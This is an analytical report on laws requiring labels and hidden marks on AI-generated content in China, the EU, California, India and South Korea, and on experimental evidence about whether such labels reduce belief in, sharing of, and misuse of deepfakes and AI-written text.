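China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put a visible or audible label on content that could confuse people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the service and the item. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader has declared the use of AI, the platform must say that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration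 but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks on AI-generated content but doesn't require it, so removing Content Credentials from uploads doesn't in itself breach Article 50 of the AI Act. Very large platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks. That law lists prominent labels as one way to do this, but platforms can choose other measures.

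A Chinese service may supply content without the visible label if the user asks. It must first make the user accept responsibility for labelling, then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The record helps investigators identify someone who passes the content off as real, but the state could also use it to trace political satire.

An amendment, AB 853, delayed the start of California's AI Transparency Act from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules. Large providers must offer a free detector and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound that gives the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. Text is exempt. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

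From January 2027, AB 853 also requires social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users to look for standard origin data and let users inspect it, and bars them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must give buyers the option of recording a photograph's origin. The rules for online services address the loss of signed records more directly than Article 50 does, because they apply to the companies that remove those records.

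India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026 as an amendment to its regulations for online intermediaries. Tools that create realistic synthetic images, video or sound must add a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They must also try to block illegal content such as non-consensual intimate images. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. A platform that knowingly ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

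The same amendment cut the time for obeying an official takedown order from 36 hours to three. Platforms have two hours to act on a complaint about intimate images. Fast removal probably helps the victim of a fake nude more than a label does. But a platform with three hours to decide may also remove lawful criticism, because checking it takes longer than deleting it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses to tell users that a product uses generative AI and to identify its output as AI-generated. A machine-readable mark is enough for most output if the business also tells the user once, but realistic fakes need a notice that people will clearly recognise. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act doesn't apply to people who merely use AI products. In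 December 2025, the government announced plans for separate rules requiring people who post AI-generated advertisements to label them.

### Open-weight models and private individuals

Article 50 applies to AI systems even if they are open source, but not to a model released on its own. A company that publishes an image generator with an interface must mark the output. If it publishes only the weights, the European Commission merely encourages it to build in a mark. Anyone who turns those weights into a product for the EU market must then mark the output.

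An early draft of the code suggested that open-weight models should have marks encoded in their weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* only encourages providers to mark at the level of the model. This change seems reasonable because most such marks are fragile. But it means that someone can download a model, run it at home and produce unmarked pictures without its provider having broken the law.

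The code also requires signatories to prohibit users from removing metadata marks. For open-source systems and models, signatories need only say in the documentation that keeping the marks is good practice. Like harmful-use clauses in licences, such a note relies on developers being willing to cooperate.

Private individuals have no labelling duty in the EU if their use is purely personal. The Commission's guidelines explicitly extend this exemption to people who make deepfakes and share them on social media. A teenager who posts a fake video of a classmate therefore doesn't breach Article 50 by not labelling it, although other laws may well apply. The app's provider still has to mark the video, so the school or the police could check where it came from if the mark survives.

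The guidelines treat any activity that regularly earns money as professional, so a fraudster who makes a living from cloned voices would seem to count as a deployer and have to announce at the start of each recording that AI made it. A criminal is unlikely to comply. The duty could give the authorities another offence to pursue, but they would first have to find the fraudster, and by then they would usually have a much more serious charge.

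China and India cover private individuals more fully. Chinese users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. China also forbids anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge a label, or to supply tools for doing so. In India, large platforms must require every uploader to declare whether content is AI-generated. Users can lie, so these rules depend on how well platforms detect false declarations. If content from an open-weight model carries no mark, the platform has to rely on classifiers.

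California has the most direct rule for open-weight models. From January 2027, websites that host model weights or source code for download may not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't put the required disclosures in its output. A provider covered by the Act must also revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure. The hosting rule could make unmarked generators harder for casual users to find, especially on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. But hosts have little reason to check the systems they offer, because the rule covers only knowing violations. Users can also still remove the disclosure step.

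## Whether disclosure reduces deception and misuse

Disclosure prevents misuse only if it changes what people do. Viewers might discount content once they know AI made it, platforms might limit its spread, investigators might trace it, and would-be abusers might decide not to take the risk. Researchers have studied viewers far more than the other groups, mostly in online experiments that show a label to randomly chosen participants and not to the rest.

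### Belief and sharing

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments from late 2023, with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post and then, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claim.

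In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 44th percentile. It had almost no effect on willingness to share the post (−0.04 standard deviations), and the second experiment also found no clear effect on sharing. People may share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, even if they doubt it. Participants only predicted whether they would share the post, so the experiments don't show how many would have done so.

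Labels on text have similarly small effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that labelling AI-written headlines reduced their perceived accuracy by 0.12 points on a six-point scale. Willingness to share fell by about as much, but that drop could have been due to chance. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels also lowered perceived accuracy in a random sample of UK adults, which represents the general public better than the paid volunteers in most of these experiments.

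### Persuasion

Readers may trust a message less and still be persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

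The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but their views changed about as much as those of people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate participants judged the messages to be or how willing they were to share them. Older participants may have responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

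This is good evidence that labels don't protect people from AI persuasion in general. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages and described the AI as an expert. A sound argument is no worse because a machine wrote it, but a propagandist who posts as a thousand different citizens deceives readers about how many people hold a view. A label might expose that deception, but the experiment didn't test whether it would.

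Other experiments have found that labels make a difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be influenced by it, so the change in people's views, which Gallegos and colleagues measured, is more relevant to misuse.

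### Deepfake videos with a warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested a more explicit disclosure. In the first two experiments, American participants watched a fictional official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. The researchers also made genuine versions with actors and put false warnings on some.

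The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video and warning | Official (second experiment) | Influencer (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Genuine video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Genuine video, general warning | 82.1% | Not tested |
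| Genuine video, false specific warning | 65.8% | 78.9% |

The specific warning helped, but about half of the participants who read it still relied on the deepfake. In the second experiment, only about 10% of those who watched a version with the confession covered by background noise thought the official was guilty. Even among people who accepted that the video was fake, 45% to 54% in each experiment used it as evidence of guilt.

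The scenario may account for part of this result. The official and the influencer were fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as a clue to how the story was meant to go. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Each group in the table had only 34 to 60 people, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

A larger experiment from August 2026 supports the main finding. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, asked 1,250 people in the UK to read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician of being the driver. Warning people that the video was a deepfake and that its content was probably false substantially reduced their ratings of the politician's guilt. But people who read the warning still gave higher guilt ratings than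 those who never saw the video.

A warning can therefore limit but not undo the damage from a false accusation. Online labels will probably do less than the warnings in these experiments, which participants had to read before watching. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* quotes the researcher Michael Wessel as saying that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engage with its AI labels.

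### Labels about origin and labels about harm

An origin label, such as "AI-generated", describes how content was made, while a harm label, such as "misleading", warns that it may deceive people. Software can add an origin label as soon as it finds a mark identifying the content's origin, but a harm label requires someone to check the content's claims, which takes time and invites dispute.

In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, labels reading "Manipulated" and "False" lowered belief by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for "AI-Generated". Those two labels also reduced people's stated willingness to share the post, but the AI label did not. In the second experiment, a label combining AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The effects on sharing were weaker in that experiment, and many of them could have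 been due to chance.

The advantage of harm labels is less clear in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a German experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan with 877 Instagram users. Each user judged whether the events in 12 pictures had really happened. Six pictures were genuine and six were AI-generated or AI-altered. In the groups that saw labels, three of the AI pictures had one. "AI-generated" and "Misleading" reduced perceived authenticity by almost the same amount, about 0.27 standard deviations. But the smaller text under both labels mentioned AI, so the experiment did not cleanly compare labels about origin with labels about harm.

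The main weakness of an origin label is that it applies equally to true and false content. Altay and Gilardi found that people were sceptical of labelled headlines even when they were true or written by a human, because readers assumed that AI had written them entirely. A newspaper that used AI to tidy a headline could therefore lose credibility by disclosing it.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested whether AI labels help people judge if a post is true. In its experiment, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged 24 posts, which combined human-made or AI-generated pictures with true or false claims. When an AI picture accompanied a false claim, a label raised the share of correct judgements from 82.1% to 84.9%. But labels also made people more likely to reject true claims that came with AI pictures.

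To see whether labels helped overall, the researchers calculated how well people could tell true claims from false ones:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of true claims that a participant accepted, *F* is the share of false claims accepted, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Labels therefore made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

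Half of the AI pictures in the experiment came with true claims, which the researchers had to write themselves because they couldn't find enough real examples. If nearly all AI pictures in someone's feed came with false claims, treating the label as a sign of falsehood would work much better than it did in the experiment. But it would work less well each year as more people used AI pictures to illustrate true stories.

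An origin label can even make false content more credible. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China short health posts written by GPT-4. When a label said that the platform had detected AI, readers found true posts less credible and false ones more credible. They suggest that some readers regard machines as objective, and that attitudes towards AI are more favourable in China than in the West. The study used only four true and four false posts, so its results need repeating with other texts. Still, it gives regulators a reason not to assume that a label has the same effect in every country.

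More context might reduce the harm to honest users. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which people responded better to a news organisation's AI-generated images if it explained that it had used AI to protect someone's privacy rather than to save money. Even with an explanation, people trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs.

### Unlabelled fakes and genuine recordings

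If people get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may assume that a picture without one is genuine. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. Seeing labels on other pictures raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled ones by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, labelling an AI picture lowered its perceived authenticity by 0.091.

This increase was a benefit where the unlabelled pictures were genuine. When the researchers analysed genuine and AI pictures separately, they found a significant increase of 0.024 for the genuine ones. The increase for unlabelled AI pictures was only 0.011, which could have been chance. This is weak evidence that labels make unlabelled fakes more credible, but the study was too small to rule it out.

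We can use these figures to estimate how many fakes a platform has to label to do more good than harm. If it labels a share *p* of them, the average change in how authentic fakes seem is:

−0.091*p* + 0.011(1 − *p*)

The two effects cancel when *p* is about 11%, or about 17% with the higher overall estimate of 0.019. Most platforms in Indicator's March 2026 audit labelled far more than 17%, but Instagram labelled only 14%. These thresholds are rough because the German participants saw labels on half of the AI pictures, and people who see fewer labels may draw weaker conclusions from their absence.

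An average effect can also hide who benefits from labelling. Careless users of mainstream tools are more likely to have their content labelled, while people who deliberately avoid labels gain any extra credibility that unlabelled content receives. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* similarly found that people who had seen labels on AI-generated images were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

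People may also dismiss genuine recordings as fake, which gives someone caught on camera an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false deepfake warning reduced the share of people who relied on a genuine confession from 90% to 66%. In the third, it made no clear difference. The warning seemed to come from the social media platform, so the results don't show how many people would believe a politician who made the same claim in self-defence.

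General warnings that deepfakes exist also made people less sure that the official in the genuine video was guilty, although they didn't make people more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings altogether. That seems right for a notice beside a particular video, but schools can hardly teach pupils about deceptive media without mentioning deepfakes.

Platforms therefore need to guard against false labels as well as missing ones. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) warns that a false label can get content demoted or removed, or damage someone's reputation, and that mistakes may affect some languages and cultures more than others. It calls for clear explanations and a real opportunity to challenge a label. An appeal would help a witness whose footage a platform had wrongly labelled, but the correction would probably come too late for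 breaking news.

### How labels affect reach

A platform that finds a mark could show the content to fewer people, keep it out of advertisements or send it to a reviewer. The labelling experiments don't measure how much misuse this would prevent. Demoting everything with an AI mark would be a poor policy, because most marked content is probably harmless. A platform would still have to judge what the content is for.

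Labels can also reduce reach because users engage less with labelled posts. Carney, Riveros and Tully analysed TikTok posts and ran eight experiments. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* reports that the analysis covered more than 1.1 million posts and that those with a disclosure received 7–8% fewer likes. The researchers attribute the drop to a weaker sense of connection with the creator, not to wariness of artificial content. The drop is therefore poor evidence that labels stop deception. A travel blogger may lose likes because a labelled post seems to have taken less effort, but that effect may not slow a false election story that spreads because people are angry.

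Two experiments at Copenhagen Business School, with almost 700 people, also found lower engagement with labelled posts. According to Sørensen, the drop was largest for emotional posts, such as an influencer's personal moment at sunset. But *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found, in preliminary data from a video platform, that labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones. This may be because creators who disclose make better videos, and the researchers had not yet accounted for such differences.

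If disclosure reduces the attention creators get, they have a reason to avoid it. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) examined almost a million LinkedIn posts and found that undisclosed AI writing was associated with more engagement. This suggests that relying on people to declare their AI use will miss a lot of content, though it doesn't prove that using AI caused the higher engagement. Software can avoid this problem by marking AI content automatically, as long as platforms keep and read the marks.

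### Tracing and deterrence

None of these experiments tests whether marks help investigators find abusers or deter abuse. The argument that they do either depends mainly on how the systems work.

To trace a fake nude through its watermark, the police also need the company's log and an account that leads to a real person. A robust watermark therefore isn't enough if the company deletes its logs or lets people register anonymously. In a hypothetical example, if the watermark survives in 80% of cases, the company still has a useful record in half of those, and half of those records lead to a real name, the police will identify someone in 20% of cases.

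A mark can help even if it never identifies who made the content. A school could use it to confirm that a picture of a pupil is fake, or a company could use it to learn that people are using its tool for abuse. Tests of watermark detection measure only the first step, finding the mark, so they can't show how often victims benefit. Providers could publish the number of requests they receive from police and victims, how many they can match to an account, and how many lead to action.

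An invisible mark can only deter people who know about it, so an app would have to tell users that it marks their pictures and can link them to an account. A provider could test whether this notice deters abuse by showing it to a random half of its users and comparing how often each half makes abusive requests. It would also need to check whether abusers had switched to an unmarked tool, which might explain a drop in requests on its own service.

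### Political deception, sexual images and fraud

Labels are most likely to work against political deception that depends on viewers believing an event happened. If a fake picture shows a candidate taking a bribe, a label gives voters a reason to doubt it, and the experiments suggest that some will. Many others will still hold it against the candidate, and a label that appears a day later won't reach everyone who saw the picture.

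A label helps the victim of a sexual deepfake much less, because the picture can humiliate her even if nobody believes it. It might help if an employer or relative would otherwise think the picture was genuine, but Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that people who accept that something is fake may still judge the person in it.

Labels offer no protection against a fraudster who uses a tool that doesn't add them. Participants in the focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* suggested that criminals could use tools that add no metadata. Even when a voice recording is marked, the mark may not help someone who hears it over the phone, because they can't see a label or check the file.

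A visible label may also fail to change what people think of the person pictured, which is the judgement that matters to a fraudster. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated what they thought were social media profile pictures. Disclosing that a picture was AI-generated lowered ratings of its quality, but mainly affected opinions of the picture, not the person in it. The study didn't involve fraud, and someone looking for a partner might react more strongly to an artificial photograph. But a fraudster could also claim that the photograph was a real portrait that had been touched up.

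### Narrowing what needs investigation

Defenders of marking can reply that it helps even if it doesn't catch everyone. If nearly all mainstream tools mark their output, investigators can identify much of the AI content quickly and spend their time on the rest.

Suppose fact-checkers receive 1,000 suspicious pictures, of which 600 are AI-generated and 400 genuine. If 80% of the AI-generated pictures come from tools that add marks, and 90% of those marks survive, a detector will identify 432 AI-generated pictures. That leaves the fact-checkers 568 pictures to examine, of which about 30% are AI-generated, down from 60%.

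Marking helps much less if the people making fakes avoid tools that mark their output. If only 20% of the AI pictures come from such tools, the detector will identify 108 of them, and 55% of the remaining 892 pictures will be fake. The value of marking therefore depends on how many abusers use whatever tool is most convenient. The users who made sexualised images with Grok did so in public on a mainstream service, which suggests that many abusers make little effort to hide.

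Marking all AI-generated content could make convincing fakes harder to produce, because people would have to find a tool that doesn't mark its output or remove the mark. But after investigators had dealt with the easy cases, the remaining pictures would include those made by the people who had tried hardest to deceive.
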